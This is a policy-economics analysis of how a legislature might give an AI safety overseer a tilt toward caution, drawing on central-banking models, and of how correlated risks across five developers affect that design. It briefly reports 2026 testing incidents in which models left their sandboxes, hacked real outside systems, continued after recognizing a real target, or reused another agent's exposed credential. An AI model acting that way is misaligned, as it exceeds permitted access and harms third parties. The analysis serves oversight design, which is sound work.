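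A government may also keep its word because it will need developers to invest again. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2005), in *Utility price regulation and time inconsistency*, found that reputation can solve the problem for utilities if the regulator is far-sighted enough, but not when capital wears out slowly and demand grows slowly. A water company's pipes last for decades, so a regulator can exploit the company for a long time before the company needs new ones. Safety tests for frontier models probably go out of date much faster. If so, reputation could solve part of the problem, and the overseer would need less tilt.

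The adaptation is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that lost preparation cancels only a share *a* of expected leniency, so that *y* = *x* − *ax*ᵉ + *e*. The public's expected loss becomes

½(*L* + *M*²)[*k*²/(1 + (1 − *a*)*M*)² + *s*²/(1 + *M*)²].

If *a* is 1, we get the earlier result. If *a* is 0, A's expectations don't matter and the best overseer has no tilt. With *a* = ½ and the other numbers unchanged, an overseer without tilt produces a loss of 1.44. The best *M*, about 0.82, reduces that loss by just 0.01, and even perfect commitment only reduces it to 1.40. A legislature that chose *M* = 0.53 because it believed *a* was 1 would face a loss of about 1.50, which is worse than with no tilt.

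Tilt might also make developers more honest about their costs. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (Fiocco and Strausz, 2014) models a monopolist that knows its own costs and a regulator that can't promise to ignore what it learns about them. An efficient firm pretends to be inefficient to keep collecting generous payments. A regulator that gives profits less weight than Congress does is less tempted to raise an inefficient firm's output later, so the firm gains less by pretending. The best weight on profits is zero if efficient firms are relatively common, and the same as Congress's otherwise. An AI developer might similarly hide how cheaply it can contain a model because it fears a stricter standard next year. The parallel is loose, because the regulator in the paper pays the firm for its service and an AI overseer wouldn't.

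### Irreversible harm

Lawfare points out that if the AI companies' own warnings are right, some harms from AI will be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so regulators have to act before they occur. The need to act early doesn't automatically mean that the overseer needs a stronger tilt toward caution.

If the public knows that the harm would be permanent, it will want more caution too. Suppose that permanence doubles the weight the public puts on the harm from leniency, which is equivalent to cutting *L* from 1 to 0.5. With *k* and *s*² unchanged, the best *M* falls from 0.53 to 0.32, and average leniency falls with it. But the overseer's tilt toward safety also shrinks, from counting safety 1.9 times as heavily as the public does to 1.6 times, because a more cautious public is less tempted to relax the standard. A legislature that has already counted permanence in the public's preferences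 would therefore be counting it twice if it added tilt for the same reason.

The loss formula is a bigger problem because it treats each year separately and assumes that harm rises smoothly with leniency, whereas a catastrophe may have a threshold. Suppose that leniency above 2 leads to an irreversible disaster, and that the shocks in the original example follow a bell curve. An overseer without tilt would cross the threshold in about 16% of years, and an overseer with *M* = 0.53 in about 1.7%. Tilt is then worth much more than the table suggests, but even 1.7% a year is high for such a disaster. A hard limit on leniency, like the one in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox, addresses the threshold directly and leaves the overseer free to respond to shocks below it. To set the limit, the legislature would have to know roughly where the threshold lies, and nobody knows this with much confidence for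 frontier AI.

### A penalty in place of tilt

Rogoff's banker reacts too little to shocks because a single number, the weight on inflation, controls both average inflation and the response to shocks. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, Walsh (1995) showed that tying the banker's rewards to realized inflation can remove the inflation bias and still leave her free to respond to shocks in the best way.

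In the AI adaptation, the overseer would have the public's own weight *L* and would pay a penalty of *c* for each unit of leniency. Its best choice now satisfies

*x* + *L*(*x* − *x*ᵉ + *e* − *k*) + *c* = 0.

Averaging over the shocks gives *x*ᵉ = *Lk* − *c*. If the legislature sets *c* equal to *Lk*, average leniency is zero. The response to a shock remains −*Le*/(1 + *L*), as the public wants, because each extra unit of leniency adds the same amount to the overseer's penalty in a good year as in a bad one. With the numbers above, a penalty of 1 per unit reduces the expected loss to 1.5, the same as under perfect commitment.

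Tilt then does harm. An overseer with *M* = 0.53 that faces a penalty of 0.53 again has zero average leniency, but it still underreacts to shocks, and the loss is about 1.6. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh 1995) makes the same point about central banks. A simple contract based on inflation works only if the bank shares society's preferences; otherwise, the bank needs more complicated incentives.

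The penalty also requires a way to measure leniency that the overseer can't manipulate. For inflation, the consumer price index serves this purpose. New Zealand's central bank law, which took effect in 1990, comes close to Walsh's contract. The government and the bank's governor agreed on an inflation target of 0–2% and listed the events that would justify missing it, such as a natural disaster or a change in indirect taxes. The governor could lose his job for failing to meet the target.

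A legislature could measure an AI overseer's leniency by counting waivers, days of extension or AI models released after failing a test. Random errors in the count wouldn't matter in the model because they average out. But an overseer can also be lenient by choosing easier tests or grading them generously, and no index would pick this up. If only half of its leniency is counted, a penalty of 1 per counted unit removes only half of the bias. An overseer that can shift its leniency to forms that aren't counted might escape the penalty altogether. Penalizing it for accidents wouldn't solve this problem, because serious accidents are so rare that a few years without one reveal little about its standards.

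Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, considers inflation targets that change with circumstances, which he thinks are much easier to introduce than contracts. In the harder case, where the inflation bias varies with economic conditions, such a target removes the bias but leaves inflation too variable. Giving the target to a banker like Rogoff's, who puts more weight on stable inflation than society does, corrects this, so that tilt becomes useful again.

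Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reach a similar conclusion even when the government can also use an inflation contract. In their model, wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts, so the inflation bias changes with the news. If the government can't adjust the banker's instructions to every piece of news, some of the bias remains, and a conservative banker reduces it.

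The same mechanism fits AI developers well, because they often hear about problems before the overseer does. Suppose that A learns of part of the shock, *f*, before it decides how much to prepare. It expects leniency of *Mk* − *Mf* − *c*. After bad news, A expects a softer standard and prepares less, so the extra leniency brings no benefit. A fixed penalty of *c* = *Mk* brings average leniency to zero, but leniency still swings by *Mf* in response to news that A already has. If *f* has variance *F* and the rest of the shock has variance *G*, the best *M* satisfies

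*MF* = *G*(*L* − *M*)/(1 + *M*)³.

This is Rogoff's condition with *F* in place of *k*². Suppose *L* = 1 and developers foresee a quarter of the original variance, so that *F* = 1 and *G* = 3. The best *M* is then about 0.48, and the overseer needs slightly more tilt than it did without any penalty. When developers foresee nothing, *F* is zero and the best overseer has no tilt.

### Agencies that are already cautious

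Rogoff's argument starts from an official who shares the public's preferences. Real regulators may already be more cautious than that, because critics judge them after the facts are known. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who has no idea how likely a product is to be good and wants to keep the worst possible criticism small. She risks blame for a harm of size *A* if she approves the product for the whole market, and for a lost benefit of size *B* if she blocks it. She can reduce her worst-case blame by approving the product for only a share *B*/(*A* + *B*) of the market, or by delaying it. If the worst harm is three times the worst lost benefit, she approves it for a quarter of the market, even if she expects to learn nothing by waiting.

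Critics don't always notice both kinds of error. In Milton Friedman's view, regulators worry only about approving bad products. Malladi contrasts this with the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's finding that patient groups have made the US drug regulator's wrongful delays more visible. In the example, if critics notice only half of the lost benefit, the share falls from 25% to about 14%.

An agency like this may need little or no extra tilt. As a rough illustration, suppose fear of blame makes an overseer with a neutral mandate behave as if its *M* were 0.6. The public's loss in the original example is then 1.74, almost the lowest that tilt can achieve. If the legislature adds the tilt that would suit an unbiased official, *M* falls to about 0.32 and the loss rises to 1.82. If the built-in caution is strong enough to put *M* at 0.25, the same addition raises the loss from 1.89 to 2.10,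 and the public would have been better off with an overseer that wasn't cautious at all.

An AI overseer would not necessarily be too cautious. Developers and their customers complain about delays, while nobody can point to the accident that a strict standard prevented, so the overseer would be under pressure to be lenient. After a serious incident, that pressure would probably reverse. Before deciding whether the mandate should favor caution or leniency, the legislature could look at how the agency's staff have handled borderline cases under existing law.

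But the overseer shouldn't choose its own tilt. Walsh shows that a conservative central banker would gain by handing her job to someone even more conservative, for the same reason that society gained by appointing her. If she can set her own objectives, she ends up caring only about inflation, no matter how much society cares about jobs. In the AI example, successive rounds of this reasoning lower *M* from 1 to 0.53, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.16. By the fourth round, the public is worse off than with no tilt.

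Another reason to want some bias, unrelated to broken promises, is that it can improve an overseer's information. In Bubb and Warren's *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (2012), an agency must work to discover hazards before it can regulate them, and officials who care more about the agency's mission search harder. They can find hazards that a neutral official would miss, but their rules for those hazards are too strict. In the basic model, if the agency values the benefits of regulation twice as highly as the president does, its rules are so strict that their net value to the president is zero, so the best bias is smaller than that. Bubb and Warren find that a president can usually do better still by having a more neutral official review the agency's rules.

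If an overseer turns out to be too cautious, the government can also reward it for admitting that a risk is small. The paper *What's the damage?* derives the best contract for an environmental regulator who cares more about the environment than the government does. The contract rewards truthful reports that an activity does little damage, but it leaves the regulator more influence over policy when the damage is more uncertain. An overcautious AI overseer would therefore be hardest for the government to restrain where the evidence about risk is weakest.

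## Estimating how far developers' risks are shared

The best tilt depends partly on whether shocks hit developers together, and the right strictness depends partly on whether they fail together, so an overseer needs to estimate how much risk developers A to E share. It can list the channels through which one cause could reach several developers, collect evidence on each channel, and split each developer's risk into a shared part and a part of its own. It should report the result as a range, which is very wide on the evidence available in late 2026.

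### Channels of shared risk

One way developers come to share risks is by using similar training methods and overlapping data. They may also train on text generated by a rival's model, either deliberately or because so much of it is on the web, and their own models may then pick up its mistakes. There seems to be no public figure for how much frontier developers do this, so an overseer would have to ask them.

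Common suppliers are a third channel. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays inside each company in the AI supply chain, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only from the way components interact. The paper is about businesses that use AI, but the same secrecy could hide a weakness in software that A and B both run. A supplier can also change a component without anyone noticing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) imagines a hedge fund whose strategy starts to behave differently after a vendor upgrades an underlying AI model, although no single part is broken and no alarm goes off.

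Developers also share testing contractors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes a startup, Irregular, that several top AI companies trust to evaluate their models.

Finally, competition can push all developers to cut the same corners at the same time, as in Gan's model of the race. Competition may also affect their contractors. Irregular says that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame these deadlines for any failure, but they may make careful checking harder.

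| Channel | What an overseer could ask for | Public evidence in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods and data | Results of identical tests on every developer's models | Several studies of ordinary errors |
| Rivals' outputs | Records of where training data came from | Very little |
| Suppliers and software | A list of critical components and their versions | Mostly general arguments |
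| Test contractors | Contracts, test settings and logs | One well-documented fault |
| Competitive pressure | Time allowed for testing before each release | Theory and indirect signs |

### Studies of correlated errors

The training channel has the best data. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, estimated how each model responded to the price gap, and removed that response. They then measured how similar the remaining behavior was in each of the 21 pairs of models.

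More capable pairs of models behaved more alike. Average capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on which capability score was used. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself.

Similar behavior limits how much safety there is in numbers. If *σ*² is the variance of one model's remaining behavior and *ρ* is the average correlation between models, the average of *N* models has variance

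*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*.

The second term shrinks as *N* grows, but the first doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimate *σ*² at 0.021 and the first term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Averaging five such models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.004 for five unrelated models.

This correlation captures more than shared mistakes. The researchers set aside only the response to the price gap, so two models that both react sensibly to an analyst's report also count as similar. The 21 pairs overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would be. The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to support the paper's suggestion that using more providers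 wouldn't address the main cause. Several of the models were also small and cheap, far from the frontier.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which copies of one language model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, adding copies brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every copy the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. This shared bad input made competent agents fail together, and when language models did all the trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone.

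Much larger comparisons exist for ordinary test questions. As Ross and colleagues summarize them, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, which they traced to shared architectures. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that agreement on incorrect answers rises with capability.

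Organizations that rely on the same model or data tend to fail on the same cases, a problem researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They find that training again with different random choices can help if a model got a case wrong through bad luck in training, but only more data will help if the dataset contains nothing about that kind of case.

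### Why ordinary errors are a poor guide to disasters

When developers train on the same data, gaps in it can cause their models to fail together in ways that average accuracy does not reveal. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind and that five developers train on the same 1,000 randomly chosen cases. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no dangerous cases, in which case all five models may get such cases wrong. If each developer had collected its own 1,000 cases, the chance that all five datasets missed them would be about 0.7%. Either way, every model could be right 99.9% of the time, and a test of a few hundred questions would probably not include a dangerous case.

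Correlation can also weaken or strengthen as events get rarer. Suppose the dangers at A and B follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. When A has a once-in-ten-years bad year, the probability that B has one too is 32%. For a once-in-a-thousand-years event, the probability falls to 5%. But if half of the worst events come from a flaw that both developers share, the probability is at least 50%, however rare those events are. The overseer can't tell from ordinary years' data which description is right.

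The "Quant Meltdown" of August 2007 is an example from finance of correlation that appeared mainly under stress. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, and the sales moved prices and caused losses at many similar funds that had no formal connection with each other.

Correlated errors can also overstate how far developers' risks are shared. A catastrophe usually also requires the developer's security, monitoring and shutdown controls to fail. If A and B built those controls differently, both models could make the same mistake but only one developer might suffer a disaster. The error studies are good evidence that a common channel exists, but they don't measure how correlated catastrophes would be.

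### One contractor and four developers

Developers can share risks by using the same test contractor, as happened in 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered outside organizations' systems during security tests run with Irregular.

The companies' statements agree on the main cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. OpenAI's statement (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents at other companies in the same test environment. According to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's statement mentions only that its partner has changed its testing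 processes, but Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security issues were involved.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a made-up company happened to share its name with a real website. But Anthropic describes three scenarios, only one of which had this clash of names. The unintended internet connection is therefore the safest candidate for the common cause.

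Besides sharing a contractor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all seem to have relied on its isolation without verifying it well enough. Anthropic says that checks on either side could have prevented its incidents, and the other three companies learned of theirs from Irregular.

The models' next actions varied more. Anthropic's oldest model continued after recognizing that a target was real, a second reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Google says its model stopped in all three of its incidents. Anthropic warns against reading much into its comparison, which wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, the opportunity for harm was common to all four developers, while the response depended at least partly on the model.

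Two other episodes from the same summer had different causes. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) connects Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI says the Irregular incidents were separate from it. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately provided internet access. OpenAI's model accounted for 2 of the 19 events, but this doesn't establish that it was safer without the number of runs per model. The UK tests also included a minor case of contagion, in which OpenAI's model reused an access credential that another company's agent had left exposed.

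News coverage made the Irregular cases look like a series of separate failures. Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies announced them over seven weeks, although Irregular had informed the relevant developers in late July. An overseer could count the cases as one fault, as four affected developers, or as eight breaches if it counts each developer's targets separately. To estimate correlation, it should record one fault that reached four developers.

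### Splitting the risk

Suppose that a fault hits every developer at once with probability *c* in a given year. If it doesn't occur, each developer fails independently with probability *q*. A developer's total risk is then

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*,

and the correlation between failures at two developers is

*ρ* = *c*(1 − *q*)/*p*.

When failures are rare, this is close to *c*/*p*, the common share of a developer's risk. The table shows the effect of this share on five developers, each with a 1% yearly risk of disaster.

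| Common share of each developer's risk | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Real faults often affect only some developers, so an overseer would want a separate *c* and a list of exposed developers for each channel.

Ross and colleagues similarly divide a model's remaining behavior into a part common to all models, a part common to one family of models, and a part unique to each agent. Only the first part creates correlation between families. In their market simulation, that part came mainly from the researchers' decision to give every agent the same starting portfolio. An overseer that tests all developers in one environment could likewise create a similarity through its own setup and wrongly attribute it to the models.

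Shared ignorance about the level of risk adds correlation of its own. If every developer has the same unknown yearly risk *P*, with an average of *m*, and failures are otherwise independent, the probability that both A and B fail is the average of *P*², which is larger than *m*² by the variance of *P*. The correlation is therefore

*ρ* = Var(*P*)/[*m*(1 − *m*)].

Rarer disasters can have the same low correlation as the earlier example, where the risk was 2% or 18%, but a much more worrying worst case. If the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, the average is 1% and the correlation is again about 0.07. But the chance that all five developers fail in the same year is about 6,000 times what it would be if the overseer knew the risk to be 1%. It makes sense to report the chance of joint failure as well as the correlation, since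 a small correlation can hide a large increase in that chance.

### Reporting a range

The Hugging Face breach, the Irregular fault and the UK tests can be treated as three episodes, two of which involved more than one developer. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of episodes involving more than one developer would run from 9% to 99%.

Counting developers makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it treats Irregular's fault as four independent observations. Developers were involved seven times in total, six of them in a shared episode, which gives an interval of 42% to almost 100%.

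The proportion of episodes that are shared also differs from the common share in the table, because a shared episode adds to the risk of every developer it reaches. If shared faults reach between two and five of the five developers, the lower end of the first interval corresponds to a common share of roughly 17% to 34%, and the upper end to nearly all of the risk.

Even this range is too narrow, because the three episodes aren't a random sample. Irregular could notify several customers once it understood its own fault, whereas a problem at one developer may never become public. Companies were also looking harder than usual. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face breach, and found incidents that dated back to April. None of the episodes was a catastrophe, so applying the range to catastrophes requires a further guess. In late 2026, the common share could be anywhere from a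 small minority of the risk to almost all of it.

More episodes would narrow the interval, but slowly. If half of 20 independent episodes involved several developers, the interval would be 27% to 73%, and with 100 episodes it would be 40% to 60%. An overseer also needs reports of near-misses so that it doesn't have to wait for 100 serious incidents.

Governments have started to address near-misses. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident (The National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The UK government said that month that it would look at how to identify and report near-misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

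The American definition of an incident covers only significant "uninstructed" actions. The Irregular cases are borderline under that wording, because the testers had told the models to break into a target and the models mistook real systems for that target. A developer could conclude that its model was following instructions and report nothing. The Irish Times reports that Google thought its incidents didn't require public disclosure because the model had done no damage. A rule that covers every case where a model leaves its intended environment would avoid both problems.

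To estimate correlation, the overseer would need each report to include:

- the cause, with a common reference number if the same fault reached other developers
- the suppliers, software and contractors involved
- the dates on which the event happened, the developer discovered it and others learned of it
- the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong

Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The other three companies' statements gave no comparable figure, so outsiders can't compare the four companies' rates. The overseer would also need to know which of Irregular's customers had no incidents, because a list of affected developers doesn't show how often exposure to the fault led to a breach.

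Someone also has to check the reports. One critic told The Record that an outside reader couldn't falsify anything in Irregular's account, which lacked dates and criteria for verifying its improvements. Developers and contractors may have good reasons not to publish logs, but they could share those logs with the overseer in confidence. The overseer could then match components and causes across companies, which no single developer can do.

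## Shared risks and the mandate: one standard for all, or one for each

When one overseer covers five developers, the best tilt may depend on *r*, the correlation between shocks to different developers' costs and benefits. For example, if a testing contractor they all use closed for two months, they would all face the same delay.

If the overseer must apply one standard to all developers, the best tilt is milder when they share unexpected shocks, but this can reverse when they anticipate the shocks. If the overseer can set a separate standard for each developer, the best tilt doesn't depend on *r*.

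### Five developers under a common standard

Take the one-developer model and give each of *N* developers its own shock *e*ᵢ. Every shock has variance *s*², and any two shocks have correlation *r*. All developers face the same leniency *x*, so the development benefit at developer *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *x* − *x*ᵉ + *e*ᵢ.

The overseer minimizes the average of ½[*x*² + *M*(*y*ᵢ − *k*)²] across developers. If *ē* is the average shock, the same steps as before give

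*x* = *Mk* − *Mē*/(1 + *M*).

The overseer responds only to the average shock, whose variance is

*V* = *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

The rest of each developer's variance, *s*² − *V*, comes from its departures from the average, and the overseer can't use a common standard to offset those. The public's expected loss per developer is therefore

½[(*L* + *M*²)(*k*² + *V*/(1 + *M*)²) + *L*(*s*² − *V*)].

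The last term doesn't contain *M*, so the best *M* satisfies

*Mk*² = *V*(*L* − *M*)/(1 + *M*)³.

This is Rogoff's condition with *V* in place of *s*². A higher correlation raises *V*, which raises the best *M* and so reduces the tilt. The table uses the same invented numbers as the one-developer example (*L* = *k* = 1 and *s*² = 4), with *N* = 5.

| Correlation *r* | *V* | Best *M* | Loss with the best *M* | Loss without tilt | Loss if only safety counts |
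| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 2.09 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

With unrelated shocks, the best overseer weighs safety about 3.6 times as heavily as the public does. With identical shocks, the figure is 1.9, as in the one-developer model.

To see why, suppose that A's tests cost two units more than planned, B's cost two units less, and the other three developers' cost what was planned. A would benefit from a looser standard and B could meet a stricter one, but the average shock is zero, so the common standard doesn't change. A weak response to shocks then does the public little harm, while a stronger tilt still lowers average leniency.

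If all five developers instead face two units of extra cost, the public wants the standard relaxed by 1.0. An overseer with *M* = 0.53 relaxes it by 0.69, and one with *M* = 0.28 relaxes it by only 0.43. An overseer that weighs only safety does better than one without tilt when *r* is below about 0.38, and worse when *r* is higher.

The losses in the table fall as *r* rises because the overseer can respond to a shared shock more effectively than to five separate ones. The formula leaves out any extra harm from several developers failing at once, so the lower losses don't mean that correlated risks are good for the public.

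The number of developers matters most when their shocks are unrelated. With 50 developers and *r* = 0, the average shock is tiny and the best *M* is about 0.06. With *r* = 0.5, *V* never falls below half of *s*², no matter how many developers there are, so the best *M* stays above 0.41.

A legislature can choose the tilt without a precise estimate of *r*, which nobody seems to have measured for frontier developers. In the five-developer example, setting *M* = 0.42 keeps the loss within about 0.02 of the lowest achievable for every *r* from 0 to 1. The correlation matters much more in deciding whether tailored standards are worthwhile.

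### A standard for each developer

Suppose the overseer can choose a separate leniency for each developer, and the public's total loss is the sum of its losses from the five developers. The problem then splits into five copies of the one-developer model, and the only shock that affects a developer's standard is its own. The best *M* is 0.53 and the loss per developer is 1.73, whatever *r* is.

Compared with a common standard, tailoring saves the public 0.67 per developer if shocks are unrelated, 0.35 if *r* is 0.5, and nothing if shocks are identical. *Monetary Policy and Welfare in a Currency Union* describes the same pattern for countries that share a currency. The welfare loss from giving up national monetary policy depends on how volatile shocks are and how correlated they are across countries, and it disappears if business cycles are perfectly symmetric.

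Tailoring requires the overseer to know what has happened at each developer. Suppose shocks are unrelated and the overseer can see the average shock but can verify only half of the remaining variance. The best *M* is then 0.44 and the loss is 2.09, so poor information eliminates about half of the gain. The model doesn't include what the overseer would have to pay for the extra investigation.

Developers would also have a stronger reason to exaggerate their costs under tailored standards. If A convinces the overseer that its costs are one unit higher than they are, a standard tailored to A becomes more lenient by 0.35. A common standard becomes more lenient by only 0.04 when shocks are unrelated, because A's claim is one of five and the overseer has a stronger tilt. A therefore gains about eight times as much leniency by lobbying for a private exception as by lobbying alone for a general one,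 and it doesn't have to share the benefit with its rivals.

Developers can still lobby together for a softer common standard. If all five inflate the costs they report by the same amount, the overseer may mistake the exaggeration for a common shock. A legislature that estimated *r* from such reports would overestimate it and choose too mild a tilt. To avoid this, the overseer could compare the reports with contractors' invoices or with the time tests actually took.

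Claims of unequal treatment are harder to deal with. In Gan's model of the race, a head start improves a developer's odds of winning, so an extension for A hurts B even if B's standard stays the same, and B will ask for the same extension. If the overseer had to extend its most generous exception to every developer, the resulting standard would be laxer on average than if the legislature had never tilted the mandate. In the example, with unrelated shocks that follow a bell curve, the most lenient of five tailored standards averages about 1.33, while a common standard set by an overseer without tilt averages 1.0.

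A common rule that depends on verifiable facts could achieve some of the benefits of tailoring with fewer of its drawbacks. For example, the rule might give more time for a test to any developer whose model has no internet access and no outside users. Developers would then face different deadlines, but B could check that A had qualified for the extra time, and could qualify in the same way. This works for differences that the overseer can describe in advance. For other differences, the overseer could grant individual exceptions that expire, and publish its reasons for each.

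Under California's SB 53, developers tailor their own standards, so the law uses their knowledge without letting an overseer decide how much relief the public would want.

### Developers that respond differently

The model assumes that a given amount of leniency helps every developer equally. *Common Monetary Policy with Asymmetric Shocks* (Gros and Hefeker, 2002) examines a monetary union where this assumption fails. It compares a central bank that looks only at union-wide averages of inflation and output with one that adds up each country's separate loss.

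Let *c* be the weight on output, *α* the average effect of monetary policy on output, and *θ*² the variance of that effect across countries. A bank that uses averages responds to a common shock in proportion to

*cα*/(1 + *cα*²),

while a bank that adds up separate losses responds in proportion to

*cα*/(1 + *c*(*α*² + *θ*²)).

The second bank responds less because it recognizes that a strong response would overshoot in some countries. If policy has the same effect everywhere, *θ*² is zero and the two banks behave identically. Gros and Hefeker cite estimates from the 1990s which suggest that the same interest rate increase affected output more than three times as much in France as in Portugal.

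They find that the bank that counts separate losses is better for the union on average if country-specific demand shocks are small and common shocks are large relative to the inflation bias. Their companion article, *One Size Must Fit All*, shows that this bank benefits countries where policy has an unusual effect but can hurt countries close to the average.

Frontier developers probably differ in this way as well. A developer with a finished model can use an extra month of leniency immediately, but one still training its model can't. Suppose the effect of leniency is 0.5 at three developers and 1.75 at the other two, so it still averages 1. With *M* = 0.53, an overseer that looks at averages relaxes the standard by 0.35 for each unit of common bad news, while one that counts each developer separately relaxes it by 0.31. Part of what looks like excessive caution may therefore be a sensible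 response to differences between developers. Gros and Hefeker's paper leaves out delegation, so it doesn't show how the best tilt would change.

Counting developers separately can also make the overseer too lenient on average. In Gros and Hefeker's model, the inflation bias is larger if policy is most effective in the countries with the worst distortions. Similarly, AI oversight could become more lenient if the government most wants to favor the developers that can use leniency fastest, perhaps because they lead the race.

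Developers also differ in size. Frey (2004), in *Welfare Implications of the Design of a Currency Union*, compares a central bank board that weights countries by size with a group of national bank presidents who each have one vote. When countries face different shocks, small ones often prefer the presidents and large ones prefer the board.

An AI overseer faces a similar choice if it weights developers by their number of users. Suppose one developer has 60% of the users and the other four have 10% each. With unrelated shocks, the variance of the weighted average doubles to 1.6, and the best *M* rises from 0.28 to 0.38. A common standard then follows the largest developer's shocks, so the overseer needs more flexibility than it would with five developers of equal size.

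### Who sends the delegates

The five-developer model has a single overseer with a mandate from the legislature. If the members of a union each send a delegate to a common body, low correlation between the members' risks can make the delegates too soft. *Strategic Delegation in Monetary Unions* (Chari, Jones and Marimon, 2004) models governments that choose their delegates before anyone knows which country will have a recession. Inflation helps the country in recession, but every member shares the harm it causes. Each government therefore wants a delegate who will push hard for inflation when its own country is in recession.

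In the main version, with many countries, each government chooses a delegate who gives output *N* times as much weight as the government does. Compared with delegates who share their governments' preferences, these delegates produce higher inflation in every state of the world and no more output. This inefficiency arises only if shocks aren't perfectly correlated, countries share risk incompletely, and the link between inflation and output is nonlinear, so that inflation helps more in a recession than in a boom. If shocks are perfectly correlated, governments choose delegates who are somewhat more averse to inflation than they are, and the union gains.

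All three conditions seem plausible for a body on which each state or developer has a seat. A can be delayed when B is not, rivals don't insure each other against delays, and leniency helps a developer that has missed a deadline more than one that is ready. Companies' goals already differ from the public's, so the theory gives little reason to expect company representatives on the industry-funded body proposed in Lawfare to favor a strong tilt, even when shocks are unrelated and a strong tilt is most useful.

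### Shocks that developers see coming

As in the one-developer model, relief brings no benefit if developers foresee it, so the result that shared shocks call for less tilt depends heavily on timing.

In *Rethinking Optimal Currency Areas*, Chari, Dovis and Kehoe (2016) distinguish "temptation shocks", which make surprise inflation more attractive to the central bank, from changes in productivity. Firms set some prices after they learn about temptation shocks but before they learn about changes in productivity. They anticipate the central bank's response to temptation shocks and raise their prices, so the bank gets more inflation without reducing the distortion. The bank can still respond usefully to changes in productivity.

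Chari, Dovis and Kehoe argue that if the central bank can't commit itself, countries are good partners in a currency union when their productivity shocks are similar and their temptation shocks are different, whereas the traditional advice is that countries with similar shocks should share a currency. A common policy can't respond to one country's temptation, so joining the union helps each country keep its promises. The journal version (2020) covers policy chosen cooperatively or by majority rule. The advantage disappears if the bank serves only one country and the others adopt its currency, because the bank then responds only to that country's temptations.

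The five-developer model can include this distinction. Split each shock into a part *f* that all developers learn about before preparing and a part *g* that arrives afterward. Let *F* and *G* be the variances of the averages of *f* and *g* across developers. The best *M* under a common standard satisfies

*M*(*k*² + *F*) = *G*(*L* − *M*)/(1 + *M*)³.

Correlation between the late surprises raises *G*, so the tilt should be smaller, as before. The tilt should be larger when the foreseen shocks are correlated, because that raises *F*.

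Suppose each developer's foreseen part has variance 1 and its surprise part has variance 3, and all five developers receive identical surprises. If their foreseen shocks are unrelated, the best *M* under a common standard is 0.45 and the loss is 1.98. If their foreseen shocks are also identical, the best *M* falls to 0.37 and the loss rises to 2.05.

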